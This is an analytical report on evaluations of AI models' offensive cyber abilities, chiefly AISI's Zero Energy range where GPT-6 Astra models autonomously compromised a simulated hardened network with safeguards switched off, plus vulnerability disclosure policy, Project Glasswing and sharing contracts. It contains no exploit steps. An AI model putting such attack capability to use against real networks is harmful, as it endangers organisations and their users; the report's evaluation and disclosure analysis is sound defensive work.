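AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted weak path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute used Zero Energy to test whether a model could find a way through a network without a planted path.

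Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate account systems, for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and security software ran on the machines.

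Each model began on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no account on it. Its task was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research systems' chief administrator account. AISI gave the models only this goal. They formed and tested hypotheses about how the protected services worked, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

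| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage.

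An attacker cares less about the price of an attempt than about the price of a success. Suppose each attempt costs *c* on average and has a probability *p* of succeeding, whatever happened in the attempts before it. The attacker then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so:

**expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate = *c* ÷ *p***

If attempts cost $100 each and one in four succeeds, a success costs $400 on average. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so its cost per success was the same as its cost per attempt, roughly $168. GPT-6 Astra's cost per success was $429 excluding the interrupted run, or $468 if that run counts as a failure ($429 ÷ (11/12)). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so its cost per success can't be calculated.

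These estimates are rough. The formula needs the average cost of an attempt, but $168 is the median, and a few long runs could push the average higher. Twelve successes in twelve attempts also do not prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty, and at that rate a success would cost $215. Neither correction makes much difference to a well-funded attacker. The speed of change matters more, as the median cost fell by 61% between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart.

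### Why $168 is not the price of breaking into a company

Several test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Security software ran automatically, but nobody watched or responded to the alerts. In a real company, a security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice something. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored password hashes, because it did not work well in the simulation. That probably helped the models, because their goal was to steal a hash. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

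An error in the router's settings also gave the models extra starting access. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the computers that faced the outside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error does not explain the gap between the old model and the new ones. However, because of the error, the test cannot show whether either Astra model would have got in from outside.

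Other conditions made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no employees to trick with a phishing email and none of the forgotten servers and old accounts that build up in a real company. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on and which may be easier or harder to attack. No human guided the models, and Zorz notes that AISI expects human guidance, a bigger budget or better supporting software to improve the results. Most criminals would probably use the models to help a skilled attacker, and AISI did not measure how much they could help.

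By the cost formula, a security team that stopped nine attempts out of ten would raise the cost of a success from $168 to $1,680. That is still very little to a criminal who demands $75,000 or more in ransom, as the one in Anthropic's 2025 extortion case did. But the formula assumes that one attempt does not affect the next, which would not hold against an alert defender. After a failed attack, the security team can see which route the attacker tried and close it. The attacker also loses servers and accounts, and has to pay for things that AISI's figure leaves out, such as getting round the safeguards.

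Customers can reasonably conclude that the price of running a model no longer protects them, and that a hardened network may not stop an attack if nobody is monitoring it. The result doesn't measure how likely a particular company is to suffer a breach. It surprised the testers. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

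### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and what others publish

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs. Its lower cyber rating, "High", covers models that can either develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though every new model could reach this level. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

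OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the higher rating, "Critical". A model reaches it by meeting either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

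OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating on 1 September, its first for any model. Its published browser and operating-system attacks are evidence for the first condition, but they cover only two products and the condition requires "many". AISI's test is closer to the second condition, since the models received only a goal and had to work out the attack themselves. AISI thinks its results support the rating for both Astra models. The missing defenders and the router error leave some doubt about how hardened the target was, but the evidence for the second condition looks stronger than the public evidence for the first.

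Customers learn less from a threshold than from a success rate or a cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating, even though the newer model did the same job for well under half the price. OpenAI also wrote the threshold's definition and decides when a model has met it. However, a threshold gives customers a clear event to plan around. A company can agree in advance what it will do when a developer announces a Critical model, without having to interpret benchmark scores.

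Anthropic and Google use other systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers. The Anthropic policy it examined used AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which are sets of protections that a model must have once its abilities reach a certain point. Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels, at which it considers a model could do severe harm without extra protection. A model that reaches a "Critical Capability Level" at Google does not necessarily meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical".

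Anthropic has also compared models with people, for example by measuring Mythos Preview against the most skilled human researchers. Most readers can understand such a comparison but can't calculate anything from it. Stelling and colleagues found that the developers' thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", and that all 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. An enterprise customer that buys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore can't use the ratings to rank their models. Results from a shared test would be more useful, and AISI expects to test other developers' models.

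### Who learns first

OpenAI staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and the company told the public the next day. The warning contained no scores or release date. In it, OpenAI promised that "relevant government agencies" and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

By 1 September a second group had an advantage. Forlini reports that OpenAI was giving a small set of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure access to the model's full cyber abilities. They included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders stronger models than other customers get. OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to admit more defenders later through Daybreak Blue. Other paying customers got the model with its safeguards on when it was released on 3 September, and learned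 about its abilities from the same web pages as everyone else.

AISI, a government body, had detailed results on GPT-6.2 Astra well before customers did. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month, and AISI published its results on 1 December. For about two weeks, companies could buy the model without knowing that it had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, although OpenAI had announced at launch that it rated the model Critical.

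Government testers may not publish their work. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the abilities of advanced models but decided not to release it. Without the framework, a company cannot tell what American officials test for or what a good result would mean.

Customers' lead time is the time between a warning and when attackers can use the capabilities it describes, and it depends on the attacker. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the first warning. Attackers who could bypass its safeguards would have had the model's capabilities from then on. Others would have to wait for a comparable open-weight model, which they could run without OpenAI's safeguards. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI found that open-weight models had lagged the best models by six to ten months in its 2025 cyber tests and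 that the gap had since narrowed.

If open models take less than six months to match GPT-6 Astra, attackers will have an unrestricted equivalent before March 2027. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability, so it could take longer. Even so, a company would be unwise to assume it has time for a two-year programme of security improvements.

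### Early warning and selective disclosure

The main argument for early warning is that defenders need time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which organisations can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers widely have the same abilities. Replacing an unsupported server or arranging for someone to watch alerts at night can take months, so a company that first hears of a new ability on the day of release has lost part of the window. Few companies could have predicted the change without help, since even AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer.

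Early warnings also have drawbacks. Attackers read them and learn which model is worth trying to jailbreak. A developer that warns before it has finished testing may be wrong, and customers who have prepared for a false alarm will take the next one less seriously. OpenAI's warning of 7 August was too general for a security team to know what to fix. Developers also profit from concern about attacks. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. AISI's results later supported OpenAI's warning, but customers had no such check in August.

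Selective disclosure, in which a developer informs some organisations and not others, is harder to justify for general information about a model's abilities. The companies most likely to be informed are large and already have good security teams. A small hospital faces attackers with the same models and has fewer people to stop them. The developer also chooses who is informed, and may favour its biggest customers. When it keeps the names private, as OpenAI did, a company cannot easily find out whether its suppliers were told early.

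Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. If AISI had given its results only to selected companies, an alarming summary could have spread without the list of test conditions. Outsiders would have heard that AI could break into a hardened network for $168, but would have had no way to learn about the router error or the lack of defenders.

Whether selective disclosure is justified should depend on how directly an attacker could use the information. A working browser exploit or a successful jailbreak is dangerous as soon as the wrong person has it, so developers have good reason to limit who sees it. A threshold, a success rate or a median cost might encourage an attacker but wouldn't show them how to carry out an attack. Thousands of customers need those figures, and a developer could not vet them all or expect them all to keep a secret. OpenAI roughly followed this division in September, when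 it published the Critical rating but restricted access to the abilities behind it. It could probably have published more in August, such as which kinds of system the model had broken, at little extra risk.

### What developers have promised

Developers have made promises about sharing, although enterprise customers hardly feature in them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House secured from 2023 onwards. One was to share information about safety concerns, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards with parties such as other companies and governments. The researchers looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024:

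| Information-sharing test | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the easiest test because they belonged to a US government consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not confirm that its members exchanged information on risks through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with governments, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

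The scores probably understate what companies do, because a company that shared privately without publishing anything about it would have scored zero. The evidence also predates the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement, so developers may well share much more with one another now, though not necessarily with customers.

All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83%, but failed the separate test for reporting a model's limitations. A customer reading a developer's account of its own model should therefore expect to learn more about the model's strengths than its limitations.

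Stelling and colleagues examined the narrower question of whether developers commit in writing to disclosing their evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest, at 77%. It promised to share summaries with the public and its staff, and to inform government bodies, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It also committed to notifying an authority when a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 standard. OpenAI and Microsoft both scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43%. It "aimed" to tell governments about a model that reached a Critical Capability Level and posed a material risk to public safety, but did not commit to publishing its results.

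These scores measure companies' written commitments, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down because it had not committed to alerting anyone if a model reached Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI alerted the public within a day of concluding that a model might have reached that level. Customers benefited, but the policy the researchers scored does not oblige OpenAI to do the same next time, when a competitor may be about to release its own model.

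None of the 12 developers promised to let outside evaluators write reports independently and publish them without suppression. Such a promise would protect documents like AISI's report on the Astra models, which includes costs and a long list of caveats.

Stelling and colleagues list the public, governments, employees and the companies' own governing bodies as recipients of evaluation results. Enterprise customers count only as members of the public. OpenAI's December 2025 post describes working with enterprise customers on safety standards and "clear escalation paths", but in a passage about detecting misuse. The post also presents defenders as benefiting from what developers learn together in the Frontier Model Forum, without explaining how the information would reach them.

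## Sharing software flaws found by AI before they are fixed

A report of a software flaw, unlike one on a phishing group's methods, helps attackers until customers install a fix, so coordinated disclosure begins in private. AI strains this practice because models find flaws faster than people can fix them and shorten the time between a public notice and an attack. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

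### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit for forging certificates, the digital documents that prove a website is genuine. With a forged certificate, a criminal could put up a copy of a bank's website that looked perfectly legitimate to visitors.

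A flaw that Claude finds is at first only a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude finds. For most candidates that people check, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and judges its severity. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the firm writes a detailed report for the maintainers.

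The report is private, but Anthropic adds an entry to a public ledger. The entry contains a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not altered them. Until then, outsiders see only dates, the status of the report and severity ratings.

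wolfSSL's maintainers had released a patch by 22 May 2026. The flaw now has a public number, CVE-2026-5194, which customers and security vendors can use to be sure they mean the same flaw.

The patch protects only those who install it, and many companies that depend on wolfSSL have never heard of it. If wolfSSL is inside a router or a payment terminal, the company has to wait for the manufacturer to include the new version in an update. CyberScoop notes that many commercial products contain open-source code but few of their makers document it. After attackers exploited the widely used logging tool Log4j in 2021, the US government and industry needed months to find and fix the affected software.

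Anthropic currently gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter targets for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

| Situation | Anthropic's target |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Public after 30 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| Any other flaw | Public after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
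| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days for a patch or a temporary protection |
| Full technical details | Usually 30 days after the patch |

Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try an outside coordinator and then publish on schedule.

Customers will hear about flaws sooner under these rules, but sometimes before they can install a fix. A critical flaw reported on 4 January 2027 would normally become public by 3 February. If the maintainers had neither finished a fix nor asked for more time, customers and attackers would learn of the flaw on the same day. The 30-day wait for technical details also protects customers of open-source software less than it may seem to, because the patch is public and attackers can compare the old code with the new to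 see what was wrong.

### Project Glasswing's results

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for fixing important software before attackers have models as capable as Mythos Preview. It began in early April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

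By 22 May, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic has not given the total number of the 10,000 flaws that partners have fixed, so that figure is better evidence of how much work they had than of how much safer their software became.

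The figures for open-source software are more complete. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in such software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an engineer's message to a security mailing list, records some of the totals from May.

| Open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
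| Confirmed as real, of those checked | 1,587 of 1,752 (90.6%) | 6,009 of 6,376 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Patched, of those reported | 97 (6.1%) | 629 (12.4%) |

The May confirmation rate covers only flaws that the model rated high or critical, while the November rate covers all severities. Neither rate shows how many of the unchecked candidates are real, because Anthropic checks the most serious ones first. The flaws counted as real also include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code an attacker can't normally reach.

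The model was less reliable at judging severity than at finding bugs. By May, it had rated 1,752 findings high or critical, and reviewers agreed with 1,094 of those ratings (62.4%). A customer who hears that a model has found a "critical" flaw should ask whether a person has checked the rating.

By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers instead of through the outside firms, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Some of the "unpatched flaws" are therefore probably not flaws. Anthropic also lowered its reported total in November after discovering that many of its findings duplicated one another, so the May and November totals are not strictly comparable.

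Even so, patching has been slow. In May, Anthropic said patches were few partly because most of the 90 days had yet to pass. That no longer explains the lack of patches for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, whose 90 days had run out by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those reports, 967 of them (about 60%) would still have no known patch. Some of these are duplicates, false positives or flaws that maintainers fixed without an announcement, but there would have to be many such cases to explain the whole gap.

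### Why checking and patching became the bottleneck

A model can search for flaws in many projects at once, but a person has to check each finding. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the models had found almost 9,000 more candidates, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. At that rate, the six firms would need years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new candidates were added.

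There are further delays after a flaw is confirmed. Anthropic reports that it has not yet told maintainers about many bugs that it or the firms have confirmed, because it lacks the capacity. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they could design patches.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks. That average can include only flaws that already have a patch. It leaves out any flaw still unpatched after five months, for example, so the typical wait is probably much longer.

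Companies fix their own code faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a code-scanning product for its enterprise customers, users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. They could find a flaw, change the code and release the fix without asking anyone outside the company. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who did not ask for the extra work and may have another job.

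Anthropic is also only one of many senders of these reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described the problem in March, before Glasswing began. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, writes in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* that it received specific, well-reasoned Mythos-based scans of two of them. It was also getting more and more reports from people who had run a model on some code and forwarded whatever came out.

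Better models only partly solve the problem of reviewing AI-generated vulnerability reports. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, and Anthropic credits such progress for the better reports that maintainers now receive. But as reports improve, more of them need careful review. A maintainer can dismiss an obviously bad report in a minute, while a plausible one might take an afternoon.

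In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will also support designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but they are less help to a volunteer who has to decide whether a patch will break other people's software.

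### OSS Scanner: reports without a human check

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic offered maintainers free, periodic scans of their projects by its strongest models through OSS Scanner. Projects that join receive the results without waiting in the queue for human review. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the service to Google's OSS-Fuzz, which searches open-source projects for bugs by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs.

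Anthropic selects established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security, and considers how exposed they are to remote attack and how many people rely on them (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). It built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

The main benefit of sending maintainers raw reports is speed. In Anthropic's ordinary process, a candidate flaw may wait months for a reviewer. If it is real, an attacker with a similar model could find it independently during that time. A maintainer who gets the raw report could release a patch before the outside firms would have started their review.

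The drawback is that maintainers have to check the reports, and the May results give a rough idea of how much work that is. If a project received 100 reports that the model had rated high or critical, and they were as accurate as the ones reviewed by then, about 62 would be serious flaws, 28 would be real but less serious, and 9 or 10 would be false alarms. Maintainers would have to check all 100 to tell them apart. At two hours per report, that would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, before anyone had written a patch. The models may have become more accurate since May, but Anthropic has published no separate error rate for OSS Scanner.

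Cornelißen seems right to argue that the scanner solves Anthropic's own problem, but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have enough time. Because the scheme is voluntary, projects that join have at least judged the work worthwhile, so it is much better than sending unchecked reports to everyone. But for enterprise customers, the drawback is that the service will help well-run projects most. A bank that depends on a small library with one tired maintainer will probably see no benefit, even though that library may be the bigger risk.

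### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse

If several companies scan the same software, its maintainers may receive several reports of the same flaw. Anthropic found many duplicates even among its own findings. To address this problem, the White House (2026) announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. It collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates and helps to coordinate the fixes.

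The scheme's legal basis is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order put the Treasury in charge, working with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. K&L Gates (2026), a law firm, notes that the scheme is voluntary and does not require anyone to report flaws. Officials said in July that the scheme depended on a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, which was then due to expire at the end of September.

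Reports come in through VINCE, a web platform at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Cybersecurity Dive, anyone can submit one, and the programme concentrates on open-source software. Its article *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) explains that software first analyses and ranks the reports. They then go to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the same university, which may raise them with the software's makers. Anthropic has said it will take part, but as of July the government had not named the participating companies.

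Gold Eagle also aims to share details of confirmed flaws and instructions for fixing them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the intended recipients as software vendors, system operators and federal agencies. The information could help companies that cannot investigate flaws themselves. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it was "a really important role for the government."

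It is less clear how flaws will be shared before a patch exists. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that officials were still building a system to get information about flaws to the people who need it without leaks. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists questions the announcement left open, including which infrastructure operators will see the findings, how long the findings will be limited to participants, and whether a participating software company may tell its own customers.

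The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's value was still unclear, and the government does not appear to have published any results since. It is too early to call the programme a failure, but outsiders cannot tell how many flaws it has received or helped to fix.

Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked and deduplicated reports before they reached maintainers. She doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts. If it doesn't, reports could wait there for weeks or months, which would recreate Anthropic's bottleneck in a government-funded office. Most researchers will also keep reporting directly to maintainers, so Gold Eagle can remove duplicates only among the reports it receives. Industry already has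 similar projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena.

Storing unpatched flaws in one place is dangerous because an attacker who broke in would get the flaws of many products at once. Companies might withhold their worst findings for that reason, or because they fear legal trouble. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the former government security chief Shane Barney warns that companies may be reluctant to report unpatched flaws while it is unclear how the law would protect them. A clearinghouse needs those reports most if it is to warn anyone early.

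### What customers can be told before a patch

Anthropic's disclosure policy has no regular step for warning a flawed product's business users before the flaw becomes public. Under the policy, Anthropic deals with the vendor or maintainer, who is usually better placed to know who the users are. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic now lets Glasswing partners share findings outside the programme, which it restricted at first. Whoever warns users has to choose how much detail to include.

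| Warning before the patch | What a customer can do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The number of serious flaws awaiting a fix, with no products named | Plan for more updates than usual | Almost nothing |
| The date of a critical update to a named product | Find every copy and have staff ready that day | Which product to search |
| Advice to switch off one feature until the update | Remove the risk at once, if it can do without the feature | Which part of the code to search |
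| A technical description | Build its own protection and look for past attacks | Most of what it needs for an attack |

Anthropic's ledger already serves as a warning, even though it doesn't name products. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, with severity ratings for flaws already reported to maintainers. A security team can tell from it that many updates are coming and could use that to argue for more staff, but not whether any of the updates will affect its own systems.

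Naming the product makes the warning far more useful, but it also helps attackers, though perhaps less than it did before AI. Anthropic has reported an average of more than seven findings per project, so a capable attacker can already assume that most widely used software has undiscovered flaws. An attacker who learns that a particular web server will get a critical update next Tuesday knows that a search is worthwhile and how long they have. For a customer with thousands of servers, a few days to find them all could easily be worth that risk, provided the patch is nearly ready. A warning months ahead would give attackers much longer to search without letting customers do much more to prepare.

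Temporary protections are harder to share safely, because a good one often points to the flaw. For example, Anthropic published a high-severity bug it found in nginx, a popular web server. The bug is in the code that copies and moves files through WebDAV, a feature for managing files on a server over the web. Before the patch, the maintainers could have told customers to switch off those two operations, and many sites would have lost nothing. But an attacker who read the advice would have known to search only that small part of nginx, which a model can do quickly.

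A vaguer instruction would reveal less. Advice to switch off WebDAV altogether, along with two other features that few sites need, would hide the flaw among harmless code. But some customers would unnecessarily lose features they use, and they might ignore the next warning. Even this approach would have been difficult with the wolfSSL flaw, because customers can't simply switch off certificate checks, and telling them to distrust the checks would have revealed where the problem was. Companies could have kept the affected devices off untrusted networks, but only if they knew which devices contained wolfSSL.

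The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of customers who receive the details. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. With 1,000 recipients, a leak would be almost certain. A maintainer can reasonably give a technical description to a handful of organisations that run critical systems, but it should assume that attackers will also read anything sent to all customers.

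Secrecy is less useful once attackers are exploiting the flaw, although it may still delay others from joining in. Customers who know about the flaw could search their logs and switch off the vulnerable feature. Anthropic's seven-day target for such flaws reflects this, but a week is a long time for a company under attack. If a temporary protection exists on the first day, there is a strong case for telling customers that day, even if it shows other attackers where to look.

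## Confidentiality terms and the vetting of recipients

A developer that tells a customer about an unpatched flaw, or gives it a model with fewer safeguards, needs some assurance about what the customer will do with the information or model. The developer can check who the customer is beforehand and ask for a contract that limits use and sharing. Stricter terms make leaks and misuse less likely, but they also delay warnings and keep some companies from getting them.

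### What a sharing agreement covers

Suppose that a developer catches criminals using its model to build fake sign-in pages for a payroll product. Its investigators have a list of 40 domains, a description of the method and the names of two companies whose staff have already entered their passwords. The developer wants to warn a security company that monitors networks for 60 clients. An agreement between them could deal with this invented warning as follows:

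| Clause | What the agreement might require | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The security company uses the warning only to protect its own and its clients' systems | It sells the list of domains as a product |
| Onward sharing | It tells no third party without written consent | The criminals hear of the warning and move to new domains |
| Named recipients | Only six listed analysts may open it | Hundreds of people see it, and nobody can trace a leak |
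| Storage | It encrypts the warning and deletes it after 60 days | An attacker who breaks into its systems finds the warning |
| Attribution | It does not name the developer as the source | The criminals work out which of their accounts gave them away |
| Accuracy disclaimer | The developer does not promise that the warning is correct or complete | A company sues the developer over a mistake |
| Customer data | It contacts the two victims only through the developer | The victims' names become public before they can respond |
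| Breach and termination | It reports any leak at once, and the developer may stop sharing | The developer learns of a leak too late to limit the damage |

Some of these terms can make the warning less useful. If only six analysts may open it, the night shift may be unable to act on it. Deleting the warning after 60 days makes later investigations harder, because a client that discovers a break-in in December can't compare it with a warning the security company deleted in October. A better rule might require the company to delete the victims' names but let it keep the domains and the method.

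The accuracy disclaimer leaves the security company responsible for mistakes. If it blocks one of the 40 domains and that domain belongs to an innocent business, it has to deal with the complaints. It is unlikely to get a guarantee, since a developer that had to vouch for every domain would send fewer warnings or send them later. But the security company can ask how confident the developer is about each domain and automatically block only those that are almost certainly malicious.

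Several of these clauses appear in a contract addendum that OpenAI was using in August 2026 for Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders. The addendum covers access to models rather than warnings, but many of the risks are the same. Customers may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. They may give access only to staff who need it, and may not share or sell it to third parties without OpenAI's written consent. They must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone has misused their credentials.

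The addendum puts most of the risk on the customer. OpenAI can suspend access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs. The liability limits in the customer's main contract do not apply, so a stolen API key could be very expensive. The addendum does not stop customers from sharing flaws they find with the models, although confidentiality terms elsewhere in their contracts might.

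### When a label and a contract conflict

Suppose the developer marks the payroll warning TLP:AMBER, and 14 of the security company's 60 clients use the product. The label lets the company tell those 14, because they are clients who need to know. But the contract treats clients as third parties and requires written consent before the company shares the warning with them. Without it, the company may block the 40 domains on its clients' networks, but it may not explain why or tell their payroll staff what to look for.

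A contract is legally enforceable and a Traffic Light Protocol label is only a convention, so the company's lawyers will probably advise it to wait for consent. If the developer takes three days to reply, the criminals could register new domains and use them to trick staff at any of the 14 clients. An analyst who followed the label and called the clients at once would protect them but put the company in breach of contract.

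The label can also be stricter than the contract. The developer might mark the warning AMBER+STRICT, which keeps it within the security company, even though the contract allows sharing with contractors. If a contractor monitors the networks at night, the company could send the contractor the warning without breaching the contract, but it would be ignoring the label. The developer might then not trust the company with the next warning.

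One added sentence in the contract could prevent both problems by stating that the label on each warning determines who may receive it, overriding the general confidentiality clause. The label would then have legal consequences, so the developer would need to keep hurried analysts from choosing the wrong one. The contract should also cover changes of label, because a clause that keeps everything confidential for three years no longer protects anyone once the developer publishes the warning and relabels it TLP:CLEAR.

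### The Glasswing confidentiality dispute

In spring 2026, a public dispute arose over the confidentiality terms for Project Glasswing's partners. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that findings originally stayed inside the programme and went to Anthropic, not to other defenders. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic had said it would share the partners' findings itself.

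Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter his office published in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He said Anthropic had made partners sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from telling other organisations about the critical vulnerabilities they found, and he asked the company to cancel that part. He argued that a large utility or hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller organisations in its industry that rely on similar software. He accepted that there should be "an appropriate vetting process", and asked OpenAI to give members of its own programme the same freedom.

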